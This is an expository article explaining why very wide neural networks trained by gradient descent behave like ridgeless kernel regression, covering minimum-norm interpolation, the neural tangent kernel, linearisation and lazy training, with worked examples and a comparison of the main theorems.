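# Why very wide neural networks trained by gradient descent act as kernel regression with zero regularisation

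## Kernel regression, interpolation and the minimum-norm solution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An input x, such as the pixel values of an image, passes through layers of simple units, and the number of units in a layer is the layer's width, m. Training starts from random parameters and n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and changes the parameters until the network's predictions are close to the labels. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly computes how the error depends on each parameter and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The error throughout is squared error, defined as half the sum of the squared differences between predictions and labels.

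Many networks have far more parameters than training examples, and such a network can usually match the labels exactly in infinitely many ways. A function that matches every label is called an interpolant, and two interpolants can differ greatly on inputs outside the training set. It is easy to construct one that predicts badly by fitting the training data together with new inputs that have wrong labels. The classical safeguard is regularisation, a penalty in the training objective that grows with the complexity of the function. Without a penalty, the objective is zero at every interpolant, so it does not favour any of them. Even so, trained networks often predict well on new inputs.

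In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The network had about 1.65 million parameters. Without weight decay (a penalty on the squared parameters) or random cropping of the images, it fitted every training label and still classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. Using both raised this to only 89.05%. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the same network again fitted every label, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the level of guessing. A network that can memorise random labels can also represent many interpolants that predict poorly on new images, so limited capacity cannot explain its good predictions when it is trained on the true labels.

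Something other than the objective must determine which solution is reached, and the natural candidate is the training procedure together with its starting point. Researchers call this effect implicit regularisation. The theory is incomplete. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey, lists only partial results for simplified models, and *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes rigorous analysis as generally limited to simple settings.

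*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that, under a suitable scaling, a network's predictions during training follow a linear equation as its width goes to infinity. The equation is determined by a fixed function of two inputs, called the neural tangent kernel. In this limit, if the network outputs zero everywhere before training, training ends at exactly the interpolant that kernel regression gives as its penalty shrinks to zero. Of all the functions that fit the labels exactly, this interpolant has the smallest norm, where the norm is the one defined by the kernel.

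### Features, kernels and the size of a function

Ordinary linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. To get curves out of the same machinery, one first turns x into a longer vector of features φ(x), for instance (1, x, x²) when x is a single number, and then takes the weighted sum f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The function can bend in x as far as the features allow, but it stays linear in the weights w. The kernel that belongs to these features is

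k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩,

a score of how strongly two inputs are linked. It is symmetric. For any inputs and any numbers cᵢ, the sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) equals the squared length of the vector Σᵢ cᵢφ(xᵢ), so it is never negative; mathematicians call this property positive semi-definiteness. The kernel matrix K = k(X, X) is the n by n table of kernel values between the training inputs, and k(x, X) is the row of n values that link a new input x to them.

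One can also start from the kernel, because any symmetric, positive semi-definite function of two inputs is an inner product of some features, possibly infinitely many. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), where γ sets the distance over which inputs count as similar, has infinitely many features, but this formula gives its value without computing them.

The weights give a way to measure functions. Where the features are redundant, several weight vectors produce the same function f, and the kernel norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest of them. The functions with finite norm form a Hilbert space, that is, a vector space with an inner product in which every sequence that ought to converge has a limit. Its full name is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, after the identity

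f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩.

Here k(·, x) is the kernel as a function of its first argument, with the second fixed at x. Evaluating f at x is the same as taking the inner product of f with this function. Each kernel has exactly one such space, by the Moore–Aronszajn theorem, which the monograph *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) sets out in detail, so choosing a kernel means choosing a norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most ‖f‖ times the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′), so a function of small norm gives similar values to inputs with similar features.

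### From the ridge estimator to the ridgeless one

"Kernel regression" here means regularised least squares in feature space. Statisticians also use the name for a different method, local averaging, which predicts the label at x as a weighted mean of the labels of nearby examples. Its smoothing kernels need not be positive semi-definite, and its predictions generally do not pass through the data.

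Regularised least squares looks for the function f that minimises

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ½ λ‖f‖²,

where the second part is the ridge term and λ > 0 is its strength. The search runs over a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, but it collapses to n numbers. Split any candidate into f = g + h, where g is a weighted sum of the functions k(·, x₁), …, k(·, xₙ) and h is orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing identity, h(xᵢ) = ⟨h, k(·, xᵢ)⟩ = 0 at every training input. So h has no effect on the errors, and it adds ½ λ‖h‖² to the penalty. The minimiser has h = 0 and takes the form f(x) = k(x, X)α for some vector α of n coefficients. This is the representer theorem.

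The rest is calculus. The predictions on the training inputs are Kα, the squared norm is αᵀKα, and the objective becomes ½‖Kα − y‖² + ½ λαᵀKα. Its gradient with respect to α is K[(K + λI)α − y], which vanishes at α = (K + λI)⁻¹y. The inverse exists because every eigenvalue of K + λI is at least λ. The ridge estimator is therefore

f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y.

On the training inputs it misses the labels by λ(K + λI)⁻¹y. If K is invertible, this error shrinks to zero along with λ, and the estimator tends to

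f(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹y,

the ridgeless estimator, which matches every label because KK⁻¹y = y. Setting λ to zero in the objective from the outset would have left all the interpolants tied. Letting λ approach zero from above breaks the tie, since at every positive λ, however small, the penalty still separates functions that fit equally well. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, draw a useful distinction here. They reserve "regularisation" for a bias that changes the predictions on the training data and use "inductive bias" for a preference that leaves those predictions alone. In these terms the ridgeless estimator has zero regularisation and a definite inductive bias.

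The kernel matrix K has no inverse when the feature vectors of the training inputs are linearly dependent, as happens when there are fewer features than examples or when the same input occurs twice. Let u be a unit eigenvector of K with eigenvalue zero. Then (K + λI)⁻¹y contains the term (uᵀy/λ)u, which grows without bound as λ shrinks unless uᵀy = 0. This term does not affect the predictions, because Σᵢ uᵢφ(xᵢ) has squared length uᵀKu = 0 and so k(x, X)u = 0 for every x. The other terms converge, and the limit of the prediction is k(x, X)K⁺y, where the pseudo-inverse K⁺ inverts the non-zero eigenvalues of K and leaves the zero ones at zero. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove in general that, as λ goes to zero, the ridge solution tends to the shortest weight vector among those with the least squared error.

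The predictions of that limit on the training inputs are KK⁺y, the projection of y onto the set of label vectors that the kernel can produce, so the limit interpolates exactly when y is in that set. Suppose two identical inputs have the labels 1 and 3. No function can match both. If this duplicate is the only reason K is singular, the projection replaces both labels with their average, so the estimator predicts 2 at that input and fits all the other examples exactly.

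### Why no other interpolant is smaller

Take K invertible again, let f = k(·, X)α with α = K⁻¹y be the ridgeless estimator, and let g be any other interpolant with finite norm. The difference h = g − f is zero at every training input, because f and g agree there. Hence

⟨f, h⟩ = Σᵢ αᵢ⟨k(·, xᵢ), h⟩ = Σᵢ αᵢh(xᵢ) = 0.

Since f and h are orthogonal, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖g‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖h‖², so every other interpolant has a strictly larger norm than f. Substituting α = K⁻¹y gives the minimum squared norm, ‖f‖² = αᵀKα = yᵀK⁻¹KK⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y. If K is singular but y lies in its range, the same argument holds with the pseudoinverse K⁺ in place of K⁻¹.

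The expression yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared norm of the minimum-norm function that fits the labels y. For example, two inputs with k(x₁, x₁) = k(x₂, x₂) = 1 and k(x₁, x₂) = 0.99 are nearly the same under the kernel. The function that fits the labels (1, 1) has a squared norm of about 1.005, while the one that fits (1, −1) has a squared norm of 200 because it must change steeply between the two inputs.

The smallest case in which more than one set of weights fits the data is one linear equation in two unknowns. Suppose the model is a straight line f(x) = w₁ + w₂x, with features (1, x), and the only example is x = 2 with label 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0), with squared length 25, and (3, 1), with squared length 10. The kernel matrix is the single number 1·1 + 2·2 = 5, so α = 5/5 = 1, and the ridgeless estimator has weights (1, 2), which give the line 1 + 2x. Their squared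 length is 5, which agrees with yᵀK⁻¹y = 25/5. Ridge regression gives the weights 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2), which approach (1, 2) as λ goes to zero.

Gradient descent finds the same line. With infinitely small steps, it becomes gradient flow, the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w), where L is the loss. In the example, the equation is dw/dt = (5 − w₁ − 2w₂)(1, 2). Weights that start at (0, 0) can therefore move only along the direction (1, 2), and they converge to (1, 2).

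The smallest interpolant depends on how the features are scaled. Replacing the feature x by x/10 leaves the set of available lines unchanged, but the smallest interpolant becomes roughly 4.81 + 0.096x. This line is almost flat because a given slope now requires a weight ten times as large. Both lines fit the data exactly, and "smallest" is defined only once the kernel is fixed.

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to the explanation that interpolation works because the algorithm picks a "simple" function. They point out that classical learning theory proves that training error is a reliable guide to test error when the class of models is limited enough, but they know of no comparable theorem linking the low norm of a single model to good prediction. Results from Zhang and colleagues on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, support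 this objection. Their minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220 on raw pixels and 390 after a wavelet transform of the images, yet the transform halved the test error. The two norms belong to different kernels, so a small norm could still be useful within one kernel, but the comparison shows that the size of the norm alone does not predict test error.

A guarantee does exist, but it rests on an assumption about the task. Suppose the labels are noiseless values of a true function f° with finite kernel norm. Then the reproducing identity and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bound the error of the ridgeless estimator at any input x:

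|f°(x) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f°‖ · √(k(x, x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹k(X, x)).

The square root measures how poorly the training features approximate the feature vector of x, and does not depend on the labels. The other factor is the norm of the unknown function. The error bound for minimum-norm interpolation is therefore small when the kernel gives the unknown function a small norm and the training inputs cover the space well. If the kernel gives that function a very large norm, the bound is too loose to be useful.

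### How the kernel view reached neural networks

The formula k(x, X)K⁻¹y predates its use for neural networks and also arises in probability. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, with covariances given by a kernel. If we condition a mean-zero Gaussian process on passing through the data, its expected value at x is exactly the ridgeless estimator, an equivalence that goes back to George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba in 1970. In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that a neural network with random parameters tends to a Gaussian process as its width grows. Bayesian inference with an infinitely wide network is therefore kernel regression. Neal's result applies to networks before training, however, and does not cover the effect of gradient descent.

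Besides training networks, Zhang and colleagues fitted kernel models by solving the linear system Kα = y directly, with no penalty. This gave a test error of 1.2% on MNIST, and adding a ridge term did not improve it. On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels had a test error of 46%. Using features from a convolutional network with random, untrained filters reduced the error to 17%, and adding a ridge term reduced it further to 15%.

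Belkin and colleagues tested the parallel systematically on six real datasets. Kernel interpolants were at or near the best test performance, and stopping the training early helped little or not at all. They also repeated the random-label test. With the Laplacian kernel, which resembles the Gaussian but has a kink where the two inputs coincide, fitting MNIST took 4 passes through the data with the true labels and 7 with random ones. With the smooth Gaussian kernel, it took 20 and 873. Although the Laplacian kernel fit random labels much more easily, the two kernels had very similar test errors. Belkin and colleagues concluded that generalisation depends more on the structure of the kernel than on the optimisation, and that depth is unlikely to be the cause of the puzzle, since kernel machines show it too and have no depth.

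A few months later, Jacot and colleagues showed that when a wide network is trained by gradient descent on squared error, its final prediction, averaged over the random starting parameters, equals that of kernel ridge regression in the limit λ → 0. Their tangent kernel is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs, so it describes how a training step on one example changes the prediction at another. Neal's kernel instead describes how the outputs of random, untrained networks vary together.

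## From weight updates to a kernel that stays fixed

Kernel regression fits a function, so to relate it to gradient descent on a network's parameters, we need to know how the network's predictions change during training. The chain rule gives an exact equation for this change, in which the architecture appears only through the tangent kernel. This kernel generally changes during training, but in a very wide network it hardly changes, so training amounts to kernel regression by gradient descent.

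### An exact equation for the predictions

Put all the weights of the network into one vector θ, and let fₜ(x) be its prediction at the input x after training for a time t. Gradient flow on the squared error, L, then reads

dθₜ/dt = −Σᵢ (fₜ(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇fₜ(xᵢ).

Here ∇fₜ(x) is the gradient of the prediction at x with respect to the parameters, a vector with one entry per weight. By the chain rule, the prediction at any input x changes at the rate ⟨∇fₜ(x), dθₜ/dt⟩. Substituting the first formula into this one gives

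dfₜ(x)/dt = −kₜ(x, X)(fₜ(X) − y), with kₜ(x, x′) = ⟨∇fₜ(x), ∇fₜ(x′)⟩.

The function kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. Its feature vector for an input x is the gradient ∇fₜ(x). On the training inputs, the equation becomes dfₜ(X)/dt = −Kₜ(fₜ(X) − y), where Kₜ = kₜ(X, X).

This derivation doesn't depend on width, so the equation holds for any model whose output is differentiable in its parameters, including a network with only three hidden units. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) obtain it by simple differentiation in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, before they make any assumption about the architecture. Jacot and colleagues average the squared errors over the n examples instead of summing them, so their version has a factor of 1/n in front of the kernel, which only makes training n times slower. The equation is approximate when the steps have finite size, but Petersen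 and Zech recover an exact version by evaluating one of the two gradients at a point between the old and new parameters.

The equation does not yet determine the predictions, because kₜ depends on θₜ and therefore on the whole course of training. But it does give a condition under which the network will fit its data. Differentiating the loss gives dL/dt = −(fₜ(X) − y)ᵀKₜ(fₜ(X) − y), so if every eigenvalue of Kₜ stays above some c > 0, the loss at time t is at most e^(−2ct) times its initial value. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses that the kernel may change during training as long as it keeps this lower bound. A network can thus reach zero training error without a constant kernel, but constancy matters because it fixes which of the many interpolants the network reaches.

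A toy network shows the kernel moving. Take a single example with input x = 1 and label y, and let the hidden units have no nonlinearity, so that f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼwⱼx. The tangent kernel at the training input is s = (1/m) Σⱼ (vⱼ² + wⱼ²). Gradient flow gives df/dt = −s(f − y) and ds/dt = −(4/m)f(f − y). Dividing one by the other yields s ds = (4/m)f df, and hence

sₜ² = s₀² + 4(fₜ² − f₀²)/m.

Suppose f₀ = 0, s₀ = 2 and the label is 3. By the time a network with one hidden unit fits the label, its kernel has grown from 2 to about 6.3. With 100 units the kernel ends at 2.09, and with 10,000 units at 2.0009. All three networks obey the exact equation and fit the label, but we could have replaced sₜ by s₀ from the start only in the wide ones. Jacot and colleagues saw similar growth in deeper, nonlinear networks. After 200 training steps, the kernel had visibly grown at width 500 but had hardly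 changed at width 10,000.

### The linearised network

One way to get a constant kernel is to build a model that has one by construction. The linearised network is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its parameters around their initial values θ₀:

fˡⁱⁿ(x; θ) = f₀(x) + ⟨∇f₀(x), θ − θ₀⟩.

It is still a nonlinear function of x, since the gradient ∇f₀(x) can depend on x in complicated ways, but it is linear in θ apart from the constant f₀(x). Its gradient with respect to θ is ∇f₀(x) at every θ, so its tangent kernel is k₀ throughout training. Training it is linear regression with one feature per parameter of the original network, and its predictions follow

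dfₜˡⁱⁿ(x)/dt = −k₀(x, X)(fₜˡⁱⁿ(X) − y).

This is a linear differential equation with constant coefficients, so it has an explicit solution. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) points out that one can therefore compute the whole course of training from the initial outputs and the initial kernel, without running gradient descent.

If we train only the last layer, the network equals its linearisation at every width, because the output is linear in that layer's weights. The tangent kernel is then the inner product of the activations in the last hidden layer, and as the width grows it tends to the kernel that Neal found for random, untrained networks. If we train all the layers, the kernel also includes a contribution from the weights in the earlier layers.

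How far the network departs from its linearisation is a matter of curvature and distance. If the gradient ∇f changes by at most h per unit of distance in parameter space, Taylor's theorem gives

|f(x; θ) − fˡⁱⁿ(x; θ)| ≤ ½ h‖θ − θ₀‖².

The bound is small if h is small or if the parameters end close to where they began. Making the network very wide makes h small, and multiplying its output by a large factor keeps the parameters close to their starting point.

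### Why the initial kernel is not random

The weights of a network are random before training, so k₀ is random too. To see why the randomness disappears at large width, take one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼσ(wⱼ·x),

where σ is the nonlinear function that each unit applies, called the activation, and all the initial weights are independent standard normal numbers. The sum has m independent terms with mean zero, so its typical size is √m, and the factor 1/√m keeps the output at order one. Researchers call this arrangement, with the factor written into the network and weights of order one, the NTK scaling. The gradient has the components

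∂f/∂vⱼ = σ(wⱼ·x)/√m and ∂f/∂wⱼ = vⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)x/√m.

Multiplying the gradients at x and x′ component by component and adding up gives

k₀(x, x′) = (1/m) Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)σ(wⱼ·x′) + (x·x′)(1/m) Σⱼ vⱼ²σ′(wⱼ·x)σ′(wⱼ·x′).

Both sums are now averages over m independent units. By the law of large numbers they tend to their expected values, and since vⱼ² has mean one, the limit is

k(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x)σ(w·x′)] + (x·x′)E[σ′(w·x)σ′(w·x′)].

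Unlike the kernel, the initial output remains a random Gaussian function however wide the network is, because its terms have random signs and their sum is scaled by 1/√m instead of 1/m. Two wide networks with different random weights therefore start as different functions but have nearly the same kernel.

For the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), both expectations have a closed form. Arora and colleagues use the factor √(2/m) in place of 1/√m, which preserves the average squared length of the signal from layer to layer. For inputs of length one whose cosine is u = x·x′, the kernel is then

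k(x, x′) = u a(u) + b(u),

a(u) = (π − arccos u)/π,

b(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π.

The hidden weights contribute u a(u) to the kernel and the output weights contribute b(u), where a(u) is twice the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs. The kernel equals 2 for identical inputs, about 0.94 for inputs at 60 degrees, 1/π ≈ 0.32 for orthogonal inputs and zero for opposite ones. When two inputs are close together, k is approximately 2 − ‖x − x′‖/π, so it has a kink where they coincide, as the Laplacian kernel does.

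A deeper network repeats the two averages at each layer. Begin with C₀(x, x′) = x·x′ and Θ₀ = C₀. For each hidden layer h, let (p, q) be a pair of Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance are the values of Cₕ₋₁ at x and x′, and set

Cₕ = c E[σ(p)σ(q)], Dₕ = c E[σ′(p)σ′(q)], Θₕ = Θₕ₋₁Dₕ + Cₕ.

The constant c normalises the activation and equals 2 for the ReLU. The tangent kernel is Θₕ at the last hidden layer. In the last formula, Cₕ is the contribution of the newest layer of weights, and Θₕ₋₁Dₕ is the contribution of all the layers below it, where Dₕ comes from the derivative of the activation. For the ReLU and inputs of length one, the recursion reduces to Cₕ = b(Cₕ₋₁) and Dₕ = a(Cₕ₋₁). Two orthogonal inputs then have a kernel value of 0.32 after one hidden layer and 0.69 after two, while k(x, x) rises from 2 to 3. The ratio of the first value to the second grows from 0.16 to 0.23,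 so depth makes unrelated inputs somewhat more similar under the kernel.

Jacot and colleagues proved the convergence by induction over the layers. Once the widths below a given layer are infinite, the units of that layer receive independent Gaussian inputs, the cross terms between different units vanish, and the law of large numbers applies as it does with one hidden layer. Arora and colleagues proved a version for finite width. For ReLU networks with D hidden layers and inputs of length at most one, a width of order (D⁶/ε⁴) log(D/δ) in every layer brings k₀(x, x′) within (D + 1)ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is probably more width than necessary, because Lee and colleagues measured an error that falls like 1/√m, as expected for an average. At that rate, halving the error takes four times the width, whereas the theorem requires sixteen times.

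The limit kernel depends on where the factors of m appear, even between networks that can represent the same functions. Most software leaves out the factor 1/√m and instead gives the output weights an initial variance of 1/m. This keeps the distribution of the initial function the same but changes the gradients. Each derivative with respect to an output weight is now of order one, while those with respect to the hidden weights are still of order 1/√m. Petersen and Zech analyse this version with one hidden layer and a learning rate of order 1/m. The hidden weights' contribution to the kernel vanishes in the limit, leaving only the term E[σ(w·x)σ(w·x′)]. Lee and colleagues show that the two versions train identically with suitable learning rates for each layer, so choosing a scaling amounts to choosing learning rates.

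### When the kernel matrix is invertible

The minimum-norm interpolant k(x, X)K⁻¹y requires an invertible K, as does the positive lower bound on its eigenvalues that drives the training error to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting NTK is strictly positive definite on the unit sphere if the network has at least one hidden layer and the activation is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded) and not a polynomial. K therefore has only positive eigenvalues when the inputs are distinct and have length one.

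The proof first discards the term Θₕ₋₁Dₕ. This term is positive semi-definite because it is a product of two positive semi-definite kernels, so it is enough to show that Cₕ is strictly positive definite. If Cₕ₋₁ has this property, so does Cₕ, because a weighted sum of activations at distinct inputs can vanish for every draw of the Gaussian variables only if all its coefficients are zero. It remains to prove the property for the first hidden layer, where the kernel is a power series in x·x′ with non-negative coefficients. By a classical theorem, such a series is strictly positive definite on spheres of every dimension exactly when infinitely many even and infinitely many odd powers have positive coefficients. A non-polynomial activation gives infinitely many powers. With a polynomial activation, the series is finite and the kernel fails to be strictly positive definite in some input dimensions.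 For example, with a linear activation, k is a multiple of x·x′ and K has rank at most d.

The result also relies on biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input, which Jacot and colleagues include in their networks. The ReLU satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so in a bias-free network with one hidden layer, f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x whatever the weights. The network's tangent features have the same restriction. For three pairs of opposite inputs in the plane, the kernel therefore cannot fit some label vectors, and K is singular at every width. This problem arises only with exactly opposite inputs, which real data rarely contain.

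The smallest eigenvalue λₘᵢₙ of the ReLU kernel matrix K above can be tiny even when it is positive, and every proof that the kernel stays fixed requires more width as λₘᵢₙ shrinks. If two inputs on the unit sphere are a small distance δ apart, their 2 by 2 block of K has a smaller eigenvalue of about δ/π, and λₘᵢₙ can be no larger than that. A single pair of inputs at distance 0.01 therefore forces λₘᵢₙ below about 0.0032.

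### Why training leaves the kernel in place

To fit its labels, a wide network has to change its output by an amount of order one, but it can do so with very small changes to each weight. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, each unit's weights change by about 1/√m. The output scales the effect of each change by another factor of 1/√m, so each unit contributes about 1/m, and m contributions in the same direction add up to order one. The total distance the parameter vector moves does not shrink with width, because its square is a sum of about m terms of size 1/m.

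What shrinks is the curvature. With one hidden layer, the second derivatives of the output are

∂²f/∂vⱼ∂wⱼ = σ′(wⱼ·x)x/√m and ∂²f/∂wⱼ∂wⱼ = vⱼσ″(wⱼ·x)xxᵀ/√m,

and all the derivatives that mix two different units are zero. The Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives, therefore consists of m separate blocks along its diagonal. The norm of such a matrix is the norm of its largest block, which is of order 1/√m up to a logarithmic factor. The gradient behaves differently, because its squared length adds up m terms of order 1/m and stays at order one. So over any fixed distance the gradient changes by only about 1/√m, and the kernel, as an inner product of gradients, changes by a similar amount.

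Chaoyue Liu, Libin Zhu and Mikhail Belkin developed this account for general networks in 2020. They attributed the kernel's constancy to the small Hessian rather than to small movements of the weights. Their account also explains why some networks' kernels change during training however wide the networks are. If a network applies a nonlinear function g to its final output, so that it predicts g(f(x)), its tangent kernel is g′(f(x)) g′(f(x′)) times the tangent kernel of f. Fitting the labels changes f by order one at every width, so the factors g′ also change by order one. For example, a wide network with a sigmoid at its output does not have a constant tangent kernel, even if it would without the sigmoid.

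The argument still seems circular. The kernel stays nearly constant if the parameters remain within a fixed distance of θ₀. They remain there if the training error decays fast enough to keep their total movement finite. The error decays that fast if the kernel's eigenvalues stay away from zero, which is what we need to prove. Lee and colleagues resolve this with a bootstrap argument, which goes as follows in the NTK scaling.

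Let rₜ = fₜ(X) − y be the vector of training errors and Jₜ the matrix whose rows are the gradients at the training inputs, so that Kₜ = JₜJₜᵀ. Suppose that, within the distance

R = 3B‖r₀‖/λₘᵢₙ

of θ₀, the norm of J is at most B and J changes by at most H/√m per unit of distance, where B and H do not depend on m. Suppose too that the network is wide enough for the smallest eigenvalue of K₀ to exceed ⅔λₘᵢₙ. Inside this ball, Kₜ differs from K₀ by at most 2BHR/√m. If the width is at least

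m = (18B²H‖r₀‖/λₘᵢₙ²)²,

that difference is at most ⅓λₘᵢₙ, so every eigenvalue of Kₜ is at least ⅓λₘᵢₙ. The errors then satisfy ‖rₜ‖ ≤ e^(−λₘᵢₙt/3)‖r₀‖. The parameters move at the speed ‖Jₜᵀrₜ‖, which is at most B‖r₀‖e^(−λₘᵢₙt/3), and integrating this speed over time gives

‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ R(1 − e^(−λₘᵢₙt/3)) < R.

Now suppose the parameters did leave the ball. They start at its centre, θ₀, and move continuously, so there would be a first time t₁ at which their distance from θ₀ equals R. The estimates hold up to t₁ because the parameters are inside the ball until then, and the last estimate implies that the distance at t₁ is strictly less than R. This is a contradiction, so the parameters never leave the ball. The argument is not circular, because it assumes that the parameters stay in the ball only until t₁, not for all time.

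Width enters the argument at one point only. The radius R is the same for all large networks, while the sensitivity of the kernel inside the ball falls like 1/√m. Once the parameters are confined, the bound on the kernel holds at every time:

‖Kₜ − K₀‖ ≤ 2BHR/√m.

This argument requires an enormous width. If the gradient and the initial error at each example are of order one, then B² is at most of order n, and H and ‖r₀‖ are of order √n, so the sufficient width grows like n⁴/λₘᵢₙ⁴. The explicit constants in Petersen and Zech's version give the same growth. With 1,000 examples, n⁴ is 10¹², and a pair of inputs at distance 0.01 would multiply this by about 10¹⁰. These are sufficient conditions from worst-case estimates, so they do not show that narrower networks leave the kernel regime. In the toy network above, the kernel changed by order 1/m rather than 1/√m, and Lee and colleagues measured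 changes close to 1/m in trained networks.

Gradient descent with finite steps also needs a small enough step size. A step of size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ by 1 − ημ, and if η is too large, this factor is below −1 and the error grows. Lee and colleagues require η < 2/(λₘᵢₙ + λₘₐₓ), where λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of K. Under this condition, no factor exceeds 1 − ηλₘᵢₙ in absolute value, so each step shrinks the error along every eigenvector by at least this factor. The proof then uses induction over the steps instead of a first exit time. If the bounds hold up to one step, the next step stays in the ball and reduces the error by a fixed factor.

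### From a stable kernel to a linear model

A nearly constant kernel should mean that the network stays close to its linearisation, but small differences could in principle build up over a long training run. They do not. Let eₜ = fₜ(X) − fₜˡⁱⁿ(X) be the gap between the two models on the training inputs. Subtracting their equations gives

deₜ/dt = −K₀eₜ − (Kₜ − K₀)rₜ.

The last term creates the gap. It is of order 1/√m because the kernel has moved so little, and it decays exponentially because the training errors do. The term −K₀eₜ shrinks the gap towards zero. Solving the equation shows that ‖eₜ‖ is at most of order (t/√m)e^(−λₘᵢₙt/3), so the gap grows at first, peaks, and then disappears because both models end up matching the same labels.

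At a new input x, the gap between the two models' predictions changes at the rate −k₀(x, X)eₜ − (kₜ(x, X) − k₀(x, X))rₜ. Neither term pulls the gap back towards zero, so whatever accumulates remains when training ends. But both terms are of order 1/√m and decay exponentially, so their integral over all time is also of order 1/√m. Lee and colleagues conclude that, with probability close to one, the network's prediction at any given input of length at most one stays within order 1/√m of the linearised prediction at every time, including the limit of infinite training.

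Their proof requires the derivative of the activation to be Lipschitz, which excludes the ReLU, whose derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The kernel of a ReLU network still stays nearly fixed, because training changes the derivatives of few units. A unit's derivative at an input x changes only if w·x changes sign. If x has length one, moving w by a small distance δ can change the sign only if w·x started within δ of zero. Since w·x starts as a standard normal variable, this holds for a fraction of about 0.8δ of the units. If each unit's weight vector moves by 0.01, fewer than one unit in a hundred can switch, and the average over all units barely changes. Arora and colleagues bound the effect of training on ReLU gradients with perturbation results from earlier work on wide networks.

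### The same effect without width

Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach showed in 2018 that a constant kernel does not require a wide network. They called the phenomenon lazy training, and they produced it by multiplying the output of a model by a large number α. Let the prediction be αf(x). In Zhao's version of the calculation, one factor of α enters through the gradient of the loss and another through the prediction itself, so the predictions z = αf(X) follow

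dz/dt = −α²Kₜ(z − y),

where Kₜ is the tangent kernel matrix of f without the factor. To change the prediction by one unit, f has to change by only 1/α, so the parameters need to travel only a distance of order 1/α. Over such a short distance any smooth model is close to its linearisation, whatever its curvature.

The bootstrap argument carries over with α in the place of √m. The norm of the gradient matrix becomes αB and the smallest eigenvalue becomes α²λₘᵢₙ, so the radius R shrinks by a factor of α while the curvature of f stays as it was. The toy network makes the exchange exact. If its output carries an extra factor α and z is the resulting prediction, the quantity s = (1/m) Σⱼ (vⱼ² + wⱼ²) obeys

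sₜ² = s₀² + 4(zₜ² − z₀²)/(α²m).

How much the kernel changes during training depends on α and the width m only through the product α²m. The kernel stays as steady in a network with one hidden unit and α = 100 as in one with 10,000 units and α = 1.

This route requires at least as many parameters as examples, because otherwise K₀ is singular and the model cannot fit some labels. It also requires the initial output f₀ to be zero or very small. If f₀ is of order one, multiplying by α makes the initial error of order α, so the parameters must move a distance of order one to remove it, and the advantage of scaling is lost. Simple constructions make f₀ exactly zero.

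Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed that whether the kernel stays constant depends on the relative sizes of the initial error, the gradient and the curvature. Increasing the width under the NTK scaling is one way to keep it constant. With a factor of 1/m instead of 1/√m in front of the sum, the output and its gradient are smaller, so the weights have to move by an amount of order one, and the equations that wide networks follow do not reduce to a fixed kernel.

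### What each theorem covers

Jacot et al., Lee et al. and Arora et al. each proved a different version of the claim that a wide network trains like a kernel method.

| | Activation | Width | Training time | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | twice differentiable, with bounded first and second derivatives | hidden layers go to infinity one after another | any fixed, finite time | the tangent kernel stays at its limit |
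| Lee and colleagues | Lipschitz, with a Lipschitz derivative | hidden layers go to infinity together | all times, with steps below 2/(λₘᵢₙ + λₘₐₓ) | the network stays within order 1/√m of its linearisation |
| Arora and colleagues | ReLU | finite, above a polynomial bound | until convergence | the final prediction is within ε of k(x, X)K⁻¹y |

Jacot and colleagues take the width of the first hidden layer to infinity, then the second, and so on. This simplifies the induction over layers, but real networks have layers of comparable width, and the theorem doesn't specify how wide they must be for the approximation to be good. The theorem also covers training only up to a finite time T, which is a more serious limitation when studying where training ends. The proof requires the integral of the training error up to T to stay bounded as the width grows. This holds for squared error because the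 error never increases, so the integral is at most T times the initial error. But this bound grows with T, so the width needed for a given accuracy could too, and the theorem alone doesn't show what happens when training runs to its end at a fixed width.

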